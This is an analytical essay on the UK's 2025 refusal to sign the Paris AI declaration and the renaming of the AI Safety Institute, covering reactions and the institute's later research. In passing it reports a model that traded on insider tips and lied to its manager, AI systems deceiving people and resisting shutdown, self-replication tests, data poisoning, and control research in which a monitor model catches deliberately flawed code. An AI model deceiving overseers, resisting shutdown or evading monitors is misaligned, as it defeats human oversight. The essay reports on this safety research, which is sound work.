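Full Fact, a charity that works on misinformation, made the most direct criticism of the refusal. In a press release issued the same day, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government was risking Britain's "hard-won credibility" on AI safety and ethics. He also said that AI-generated misinformation could damage public health and disrupt democracy, and that ministers were leaving technology companies to decide how to define, label and handle it.

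Full Fact had more reason than most to want the government to sign, because information integrity was one of only two subjects on which the declaration's safety passage promised further work. Dudfield relied instead on an argument about reputation, which is difficult to measure, and the best evidence from the time is mixed. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the summit had gone badly but still put Britain and America ahead of other countries in technical expertise on AI security. A country can keep a reputation for expertise without signing a communiqué, though it may find it harder to persuade others to sign the next one.

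The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the declaration's text before it criticised the UK's refusal to sign. On 10 February, in UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025), it complained that the summit's agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier meetings. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the declaration included no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. She also saw a widening gap between the safety the public expected and governments' efforts to regulate. She welcomed some of the summit's results, including the coalition for sustainable AI, which the UK had joined, and a new foundation to fund AI in the public interest.

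Her colleague Michael Birtwistle responded to the refusal, telling the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". This was a fair criticism of the government's explanation, as ministers' answers over the next five months showed. But he did not say that the UK should have signed, and it would have been awkward for Ada to demand that the government sign a text Ada had called too weak the day before.

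Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data was blunter, saying in Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether the government objected to any particular part of the declaration or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, supported the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that he welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners. He also doubted that the industry's growing need for energy was easy to reconcile with environmental responsibility. That reason for supporting the refusal fits poorly with the government's own position, since it had just joined a coalition on sustainability.

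### Campaigners and safety researchers

The advocates most worried about catastrophe directed their anger at the declaration's text. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity" and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He particularly objected that it didn't mention the global security risks of superintelligence. PauseAI had tried to influence the agenda beforehand. Its 4 February update to supporters described a petition asking the organisers and national delegations to make safety the focus of this summit and later ones (Vinje, 2025), but the petition did not succeed.

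Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". In *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025), he objected that the only method the signatories offered for making AI safe was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless".

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said afterwards that this weakness "led countries not to sign". *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) gives his full argument that empty words were a step backwards for international cooperation and that the next summit would have to start again with secure and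 controllable AI as its aim. Tegmark's account matches the reasons Britain gave but does not fit the United States, whose vice-president had come to Paris to argue against caution.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, found some hope in the British decision. They thought the refusal, together with continued spending on AISI, could be a sign that ministers were willing to defend what the Bletchley summit had started and to treat safety expertise as a competitive advantage. They imagined the UK and the EU forming a bloc for managing AI risk. This was a generous interpretation, because the government had given security as a reason for refusing but had not proposed a stronger text of its own.

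### Disliking both the text and the refusal

Advocates who wanted to oppose the government over the Paris declaration had to decide what to object to. They could criticise the contents of the Action Plan because ministers had written it, but other governments had written the declaration, and British ministers had rejected it partly for being too weak on security. The declaration was weak, and an advocate who wanted governments to test frontier models had no good reason to defend it. The same advocate might still have disliked seeing Britain refuse it without offering anything better, alongside an American administration hostile to safety rules.

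Ada and Downing Street both thought the text did not go far enough, but for different reasons. Marcus wanted ways to hold companies accountable for the harm they cause, while the government wanted answers to questions about national security. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not properly address existing harms, which critics of earlier summits had expected Paris to give more weight.

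Some people who thought previous summits had focused too much on catastrophe liked the declaration, and so regretted the refusal to sign it. The Oxford academics welcomed its shift away from existential threats. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued that by not signing, Britain and America had missed a chance to cement the sidelining of speculative risks. If that is right, ControlAI had some reason to be glad that Britain did not sign, whatever the government's motives.

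Others treated the refusal as a reversal of Labour's plans to regulate AI, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. This overstates the declaration's importance, because it would not have placed a legal duty on any company, and signing it would not have brought the promised bill any closer. The delay to the bill was a separate failure, and a more serious one for anyone who wanted binding regulation.

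The criticism had no traceable effect on the decision. The BBC, the Guardian and Computer Weekly reported Full Fact's statement, and members of both Houses of Parliament asked about the refusal at least four times by July. The coverage may have helped prompt those questions, though none of the published exchanges mentions an advocacy group. Ministers gave the same two reasons in February and July, and none of the four answers suggested that they might change their minds. The Élysée Palace had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, but Britain did not, and three days later ministers removed "Safety" from AISI's name. The UK signed a different text in New Delhi a year later, and nothing connects that decision to what Full Fact or Ada had said about Paris.

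## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The new name got most of the attention, but he also gave AISI new work and new partners in defence, and ruled out further work on one subject it had studied.

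### What ministers announced

According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the speech, the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Explaining the change in an interview for ITN, Kyle told Brooksl that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

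Some of the work was new, however. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) to study, among other subjects, how to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children. Ministers were already planning to ban possession of AI tools optimised for that purpose. Officials' 2023 list of AISI's planned tests included help with cybercrime but not fraud or abuse images.

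AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses. Its other partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added that he had told AISI to test models from any country, openly released or not. AISI would share the results with allies but not with the public. He assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

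The statement that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" caused the most trouble. Kyle told the conference that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as discrimination. The mention of free speech is odd, because none of the tests planned in 2023 covered it. It makes more sense as a message to Washington, where the new administration was hostile to anything that resembled policing opinion. According to Tech Brew (2025), Politico noticed that AISI had changed its website in ways that matched themes in JD Vance's Paris speech.

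On the same day, the government published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), an agreement with the American company that makes the Claude models. The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find public services online, and agreed to continue Anthropic's research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is voluntary and does not commit the government to buying anything, but DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with help for people looking for work.

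### Whether the work would change

Kyle said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change," but the same release excluded bias from the institute's work. Both statements could be true only if the institute had not been working on bias.

The institute had done some research on bias. A year earlier, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published a test of whether language models give different career advice to teenagers of different sex or class. The researchers wrote profiles with the same interests and personality but changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. The model played the part of a friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time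 and historian 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could plausibly affect a person's later earnings.

They also repeated an earlier academic study of image generators, using newer models. The pictures were better but still showed the same stereotypes, and when prompted for "a poor white person", some models generated faces that were mostly not white.

It is less clear how much of this work AISI was still doing by 2025. In the same post, the researchers said that their next studies of AI's effects on society would focus on people's psychology and beliefs. That November, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had tested 16 models. The tests they listed covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "impacts on society". Only the last of these could have included bias. Kyle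 may therefore have been nearly right about what most of the staff were doing when he spoke.

He was wrong about the remit. Politico's list of the website changes, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, shows that AISI rewrote its reasons for testing models. It replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", and "public accountability" with keeping the "public safe and secure". It also removed references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to individual welfare. AISI would have had little reason to make these edits if its purpose had stayed the same.

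In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa (2025) thought the edits were part of an effort by Britain and America to erase the vocabulary of AI safety. She called "societal resilience" obscure. Matt Clifford had used the phrase in the Action Plan a month earlier, so it was not borrowed from Vance.

Ten days after Munich, Kyle described the exclusion to Parliament in two different ways. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on" and that their work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The statement would still allow the institute to run the careers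 test again, but it is hard to see how the letter would.

### Ian Hogarth's reply

Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired AISI, defended the change as largely a continuation of the institute's existing work. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in the press release, adding that its scientists had always concentrated on serious risks to the public.

This is mostly fair as a description of priorities. It matches AISI's headline test results from 2024. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, who was not trying to help Hogarth, also said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that AISI's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks".

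Hogarth's claim does not describe the remit accurately. The UK government included bias in its 2023 plans for testing and suggested that AISI might build tools to search training data for it. In February 2024, AISI made societal impacts one of four subjects for its pre-release model tests. Meyer also objected to Hogarth's claim, citing AISI's call for grant applications on such subjects.

The claim also depends on what "security" includes. At the Bletchley summit, AISI had presented a demonstration by Apollo Research in which a language model managed a share portfolio for an imaginary company. Although the model could identify insider trading as illegal, it acted on a tip about a merger 70% of the time, and often lied to its manager about doing so. The experiment involved no attacker, and most people would call this a safety problem.

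Hogarth evidently meant to include such cases. In a second statement, quoted by Transformer, he said that bad actors were not the only threat to security and that AISI still took seriously the risk of losing control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities. This fits his history, since he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). If security covers both attackers and systems that escape control, then AISI did concentrate on it from the beginning, but it also did other things, one of which ministers took away.

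### Reports that loss of control had been dropped

Several journalists concluded that AISI had abandoned work on catastrophic risk as well as bias. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok". Slashdot's *UK Drops 'Safety' From Its AI Body, Inks Partnership With Anthropic* quotes a TechCrunch report that the institute was shifting from existential risk and bias toward cybersecurity.

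The press release explains the mistake, since it lists weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse, which all require a human perpetrator, but does not mention loss of control. Meyer's article first appeared shortly after midnight, British time, before Kyle gave his speech in Munich. In the speech, Kyle said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Few ministers anywhere had warned of this so strongly, though Kyle had earlier in the speech rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

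He was more restrained with Parliament. In both the statement and the letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government did not know the full extent of these risks and could not afford to ignore them. But he left out the passages on human control and catastrophe, and neither document included loss of control among its examples of what AISI studied, although AISI was working on it.

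The work continued, and the AI Security Institute later listed autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight among its main risks. Journalists were wrong to report that the work had been dropped, but they had good reason to think it had, because ministers left the subject out of the document journalists were most likely to read.

Some of the confusion comes from differing uses of the word "security". Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside attack. That definition would exclude AISI's best-known tests, which check whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) uses the more common distinction, in which safety means preventing harm in general and security means preventing harm from an adversary. Kyle used "security" for any danger serious enough to concern the state. A critic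 and a minister could therefore honestly disagree about what the same press release covered.

### Who would deal with bias

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the announcement on the day. Its associate director Michael Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. The fullest text of his statement, in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, praises quick action on criminal misuse and accepts that every government must deal with threats to national security. But he objected that the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment had not gone away. He said ministers had promised to tackle such harms through AISI, and it was unclear whether they still had a plan to do so "if not in AISI".

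Meyer likewise asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer when his article appeared. Kyle addressed the question in his letter to Onwurah, saying that DSIT was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of ways to reduce bias.

This is only a partial answer, because helping people develop remedies for bias is different from checking a new frontier model for bias before its public release, and Kyle did not assign those checks to anyone. AISI's remit was never a full answer either. It studied frontier models, so it would not normally have examined the software that councils and benefits offices use to make decisions about people. Birtwistle was right that ministers had left a gap, but part of it had existed since 2023.

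He also used the argument about public trust that Ada had made against the Action Plan. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against the technology. These actual failures were better evidence than another poll. But Kyle also used the trust argument. He told the Munich audience that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, and concluded that AISI should concentrate on security. Ministers can accept that they need to reassure people and still choose which dangers to address.

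Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a charity concerned with misinformation, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development", three days after criticising the refusal to sign the Paris declaration. He feared that the government would stop asking what data companies use to train their models and leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. The announcement was also ambiguous about disinformation. Bhatti took it to mean that AISI would no longer consider the subject, but the press release does not mention it, and Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against "democratic values". That phrase could cover a foreign disinformation campaign, but probably not ordinary false health advice from a chatbot.

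### Defence, industry and adoption

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, was more worried about AISI's new partners. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in the armed forces and security services. She argued that this could itself endanger national security, because the models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these problems, but feared that it would instead give the systems superficial checks and a "clean chit" before they were ready.

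Khlaaf read more into the partnership than ministers had announced. They had asked the laboratory to help assess what malicious users could do with frontier models, and had not asked AISI to approve models for military use. But her other demand, that testing be "insulated from industry partnerships", applied directly to the government's memorandum with Anthropic from the same day. The memorandum covered both the government's hopes of using the company's products and AISI's research into their risks, and the same department was responsible for both. Nobody has shown that the arrangement influenced a test result, but it gives a department that wants to buy a model a reason to hope that the model tests well.

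Bhatti objected from the opposite direction, saying that Kyle should have turned AISI into an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for advice on putting AI to use. She argued that this would have done more for progress than testing for narrow risks, and that changing one word in the name "achieves little". She also thought the Paris summit had cast doubt on AISI's relevance, since China, France and the United States were focusing on adopting AI.

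Bhatti and Khlaaf both thought the new name would solve nothing, but their remedies conflict. An institute that advised hospitals and ministries to adopt AI would have an interest in finding that it worked, and Khlaaf wanted to keep testers free from that pressure. The government also had other ways to promote adoption, including most of the Action Plan, but no other part of the British state had AISI's arrangements for testing frontier models before release.

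### Responses from people worried about catastrophe

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, welcomed the change as "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks", disagreeing with people who said Britain was turning away from them. He described the renaming as mainly an attempt to "suck up to Trump", but argued that it was sensible anyway. In his view, grouping bias and catastrophic risks together as "safety" had made it harder to act on either, because Republicans would block a whole package if they disliked one part. He called bias very important but politically hopeless in the near future, and expected the word "security" to attract less hostility.

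Hashim's evidence came from Congress and applies poorly to Westminster. Ada, the organisation most attached to work on bias, had supported Labour's promised frontier law, and Hashim gave no example of concern about bias blocking a British safety measure. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that legislation was instead delayed by fear of losing investment from American companies, and dropping bias from AISI's remit would not reduce that fear.

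*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues against separating the two subjects. It contends that the best definition of the field includes bias, surveillance and economic harm along with terrorism and uncontrollable machines, and that researchers working on these problems should collaborate more. It also argues that if a definition leads policymakers to ignore work that would reduce harm, that is a practical reason to change it. Hashim could accept the philosophical argument and still think that combining the subjects is politically unwise.

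Two American groups took other positions. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted the new name on condition that nothing else changed. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. The Center for AI Policy feared that AISI would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but ignoring the plane's condition. It noted that AI systems had already deceived people and resisted being shut down, and that similar faults in a power grid or on a battlefield could be devastating. Kyle's speech answers most of this objection, but the press release does not.

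ControlAI seems to have published no response to the renaming. UKAuthority, the Independent and Fortune quoted Ada, and the Independent also quoted Full Fact, but none of them quoted ControlAI, PauseAI UK or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. These groups did not necessarily approve of the change, and one that wants superintelligence prohibited may not care much what the government calls its testing body. But the British organisations that criticised the decision in the national press were the ones concerned with present harms.

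### Different losses

Ada and Full Fact had lost part of a public institution. In its 2023 plans for AISI, the UK government had named Ada among the organisations whose work would inform its tests of AI's effects on society. Ada could continue its own research, but it lacked AISI's access to some models before their release and could not publish findings with the authority of the state. A charity could show a minister evidence like the careers test, but nobody in government now had clear responsibility for producing more of it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the change left people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge how the state deals with the technology.

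Organisations focused on catastrophic risk kept the tests they cared about most, and Kyle, a cabinet minister, had said on record that losing control of advanced AI must be avoided at all costs. According to Transformer, he had also told the Times a few days earlier that companies' voluntary agreements to submit models for testing would become mandatory. These organisations did lose the word "safety" from the institute's name, and some clarity. *Position* (2026) groups the renaming with similar changes in America and at the summits, as part of a general move away from testing for catastrophic risks before release. The paper's claim is about how governments present their work, and it grants that each change had its own cause. A change in presentation can affect what ministers later decide to fund, but this one stopped none of AISI's tests in February 2025.

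Rachovitsa reports that Britain and America also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the network rejected the idea. The director of South Korea's institute said of the new policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

The unequal losses made a joint protest less likely. Ada and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had signed the same statement at Bletchley, when both wanted the government to do more. Now Ada's side had a grievance, while the Centre's side had, at worst, a worry about wording. But both were vulnerable because a minister could change AISI's remit without a vote in Parliament. Kyle had removed a subject with a speech and a press release, and a later minister could remove loss of control in the same way. Both sides therefore had a reason to hold the government to its January promise to make AISI a statutory body.

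## What the institute did after it was renamed

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, people disagreed about what it would do next. Some journalists reported that it was giving up its work on loss of control. Ayesha Bhatti believed it would no longer consider disinformation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute saw no clear plan for the work on bias that Kyle had ruled out. Kyle said AISI's work would not change. By late 2026, AISI had published enough research to test most of these claims.

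The institute's publications are better evidence of what work it continued than of what it dropped, because it has never published everything. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute planned to keep its methods confidential and release only some of its results. *Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2025, omits details of its work on dual-use science.

### Money, staff and subjects

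AISI's budget appears to have stayed roughly level. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year. In a January 2026 progress report on the Action Plan, the UK government said AISI had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The Tony Blair Institute's September 2024 paper had mentioned £400 million to the end of the decade, or about £67 million a year if that meant six years.

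The number of technical staff roughly tripled, however, and most of the research continued or grew:

| Work | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 by January 2026 | Grew |
| Frontier models tested | 16 by November 2024 | 30 by January 2026 | Continued |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Main subjects of the first headline results | Harder cyber tests, with results for named models | Grew |
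| Alignment and control | Early studies, some by outside groups | Dedicated teams and a £27 million grant fund | Grew |
| Criminal misuse | Cybercrime | New work on fraud and child abuse images | Grew |
| Persuasion and manipulation | In the 2023 plans | Experiments with tens of thousands of people | Grew |
| Grants for societal safety | First round opened in October 2024 | 20 awards in April 2025, then no second round | Stopped after one round |
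| Bias | Test results in February 2024 | No tests on AISI's blog | Stopped |

In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the institute had tested more frontier systems than ever. That is true of the running total, but the figures suggest that it tested about as many models in 2025 as in its first year. Beaumont also wrote that AISI had shifted to "a clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected. Beaumont therefore did not share Kyle's view that the work had stayed the same.

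### Loss of control

AISI continued its work on loss of control without a visible break. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, it published *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post on ways to prevent both misuse and loss of control. The post warned that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems, and that AI's abilities were growing faster than the means of managing them.

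The research agenda followed in May. It covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and "human influence", meaning AI's ability to manipulate people. It also includes three programmes for reducing risk. The first tests the safeguards meant to stop people misusing a model. The second, control research, assumes that a model may be working against its operators and looks for ways to prevent damage, for example by having a second AI monitor it. The third, alignment research, tries to build models that do not attempt harm.

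The alignment team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to study how to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence". The next day, the team wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that no known technical method was reliable beyond AGI. ControlAI would agree, although it wants the law to prohibit superintelligence, while AISI was looking for ways to make it safe.

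AISI also took up research it had earlier left to partners. For the Bletchley summit, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had one model write code with deliberate flaws and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time, which suggested that people might struggle to supervise systems more capable than the tools used to check them. By October 2025 AISI had its own control team and had released ControlArena, free software for experiments on containing untrustworthy models. It had also written 50 tasks to measure whether an AI could copy itself across the internet without help. The Center for AI Policy had feared that AISI would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, but this work addressed the risk of a model escaping its operators, which involves no human perpetrator.

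### Cyber attacks and crime

AISI did the new work on crime that Kyle had announced. Its staff asked models for help with offences such as embezzlement and measured how often the models complied. Later they developed a way to test how far AI can assist with complex frauds. In December 2025 they described their work with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated images of child abuse.

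Kyle had also told AISI to test models from any country. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* reports that in a 2026 comparison, two openly released Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Such results matter for security because a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

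AISI published results for named models, although Kyle had said in Munich that it would share its results with allies and not with the public. In December 2025 it also released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of testing. Beaumont described the report's main findings as rapid growth in AI's abilities in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering, along with better safeguards.

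The most striking cyber results came from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI can attack without touching a real network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat AISI's small, weakly defended range. Eight months later, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised a much better protected company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The testers had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

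Nobody was actively defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and an error in the setup gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not mean that they could break into any real company for $168. But AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. This was the sort of information ministers had wanted when they put "security" in the institute's name.

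### Persuasion and other effects on society

The 2025 agenda replaces societal impacts with two areas, human influence and societal resilience, and describes the second as new. *Navigating the uncharted*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, lists the resilience team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also wrote about chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm. Several of these harms are already occurring, so the renaming did not confine AISI to future catastrophes.

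The resilience team published little, though. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had filed only two blog posts under resilience, both from July 2025. Related work appeared elsewhere on the blog, including a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents. It also included a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity, a subject that has as much to do with growth as with safety.

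Research on human influence did much better. AISI studied how people use chatbots for political information. In December 2025 it also published experiments on what makes AI persuasive, with more than 76,000 participants, in the journal Science. Bhatti was wrong that the institute would stop considering disinformation.

In June 2026, AISI and Oxford researchers compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than both laypeople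 and elite competitive debaters.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI was also about three times as effective at raising real donations to charity. The people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers had listed beforehand, such as stirring emotions and explaining what a donation would achieve. The conversations were all in writing, so canvassers may still have the advantage on a doorstep.

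The study is good evidence that research on AI's social effects survived. It also suggests that such research had a better chance of surviving if it counted as security research too. The UK government's 2023 plans for AISI listed persuasion twice, among the abilities that malicious users could exploit and among societal impacts, but listed bias only among societal impacts. In the 2025 agenda, officials could describe manipulation as a cause of "large-scale social instability" and a possible step toward loss of control.

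In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* offered grants for research into the wider effects of using AI in fields such as education, health and finance, and mentioned future phases of the programme. In January 2025 ministers said they would seek more money for it. That April, the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards from more than 300 applications. The Alan Turing Institute received one to study disinformation during security incidents. Other projects concerned risk training for union workers, decisions in local government, and AI that can work out where somebody took a photograph.

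These awards came after the renaming, but AISI had invited applications before it. No second round appears on the blog up to late October 2026. Researchers could still apply to AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, but proposals had to fit the institute's remit, according to its *Grants* page. The societal programme thus lost its separate funding, and its subjects had to compete with research on cyber attacks and safeguards.

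### Who took over bias

One part of the 2025 agenda comes close to AISI's old work on bias: staff planned to study whether career advice from AI helps or harms people's wellbeing. This differs from the 2024 careers test's focus on bias, since a teenager could be quite happy with biased advice. No title or summary on AISI's blog between the renaming and late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination. Individual researchers may have studied the subject elsewhere, but it was no longer a visible part of the programme.

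Kyle had left bias partly to his department's work on AI assurance. By January 2026 that work included an £11 million innovation fund, which was not yet open for applications, and a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The government had also given regulators £3.6 million to improve their understanding of AI. These measures could help a company or regulator check a particular product for bias.

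No public body appears to have taken over AISI's bias tests of frontier models, so the gap that Ada's Michael Birtwistle had pointed out remained. In 2026 the government abolished DSIT, the department that was supposed to deal with bias. It is hard to judge how much was lost in practice, because AISI had published only one set of bias results in its first fifteen months and might have done little more under its old name.

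### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on making AI follow human intentions. It began with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the total reached £27 million. The 20 societal grants, at up to £200,000 each, totalled at most £4 million.

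The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full versions. Sixty projects won grants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, for example by deciding what a system remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is developing an AI that proposes explanations, checks them in plain language, and has as little capacity as possible to pursue its own aims.

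Ministers described this work differently from the researchers doing it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented alignment as a way to build public trust in technologies that were changing public services and creating jobs. The alignment team had said on LessWrong that it wanted to prevent "egregious harm" from systems outside human control. A minister interested in growth and a researcher afraid of superintelligence could support the same project for different reasons.

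The Alignment Project's future is less secure than its first year suggests. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to open another round that summer. By August, AISI's page *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

### Joint research and staff moves

AISI had worked with outside safety groups from the start. Besides Redwood, METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, contributed to the demonstrations at Bletchley. After the renaming, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how small amounts of malicious training data can corrupt a model. AISI also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, and Beaumont reported that it found dozens.

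People also moved between AISI, companies and safety organisations. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, whom AISI had hired to lead its work on societal impacts, stayed on as a research director. Peter Wallich, a senior adviser on AI risk, left for the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

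Cooperation worked for researchers worried about catastrophe. They accepted the word "security" and received more colleagues, money for alignment research, and access to models that few outsiders could test. They might have lost some of this by fighting the name publicly, and it is hard to see what they would have gained. This argument does not apply to people who study bias, because accepting the new name did not bring their subject back.

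### Dependence on government and companies

One drawback of the arrangement was that AISI still relied on companies' goodwill for what its *About* page calls "privileged access" to their development methods. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had wanted testing to be independent of industry partnerships, but AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in 2025 and announced partnerships with the voice AI company ElevenLabs and with Microsoft in 2026. She also feared that AISI would approve military systems after superficial checks, and it is impossible to tell from published work whether it has.

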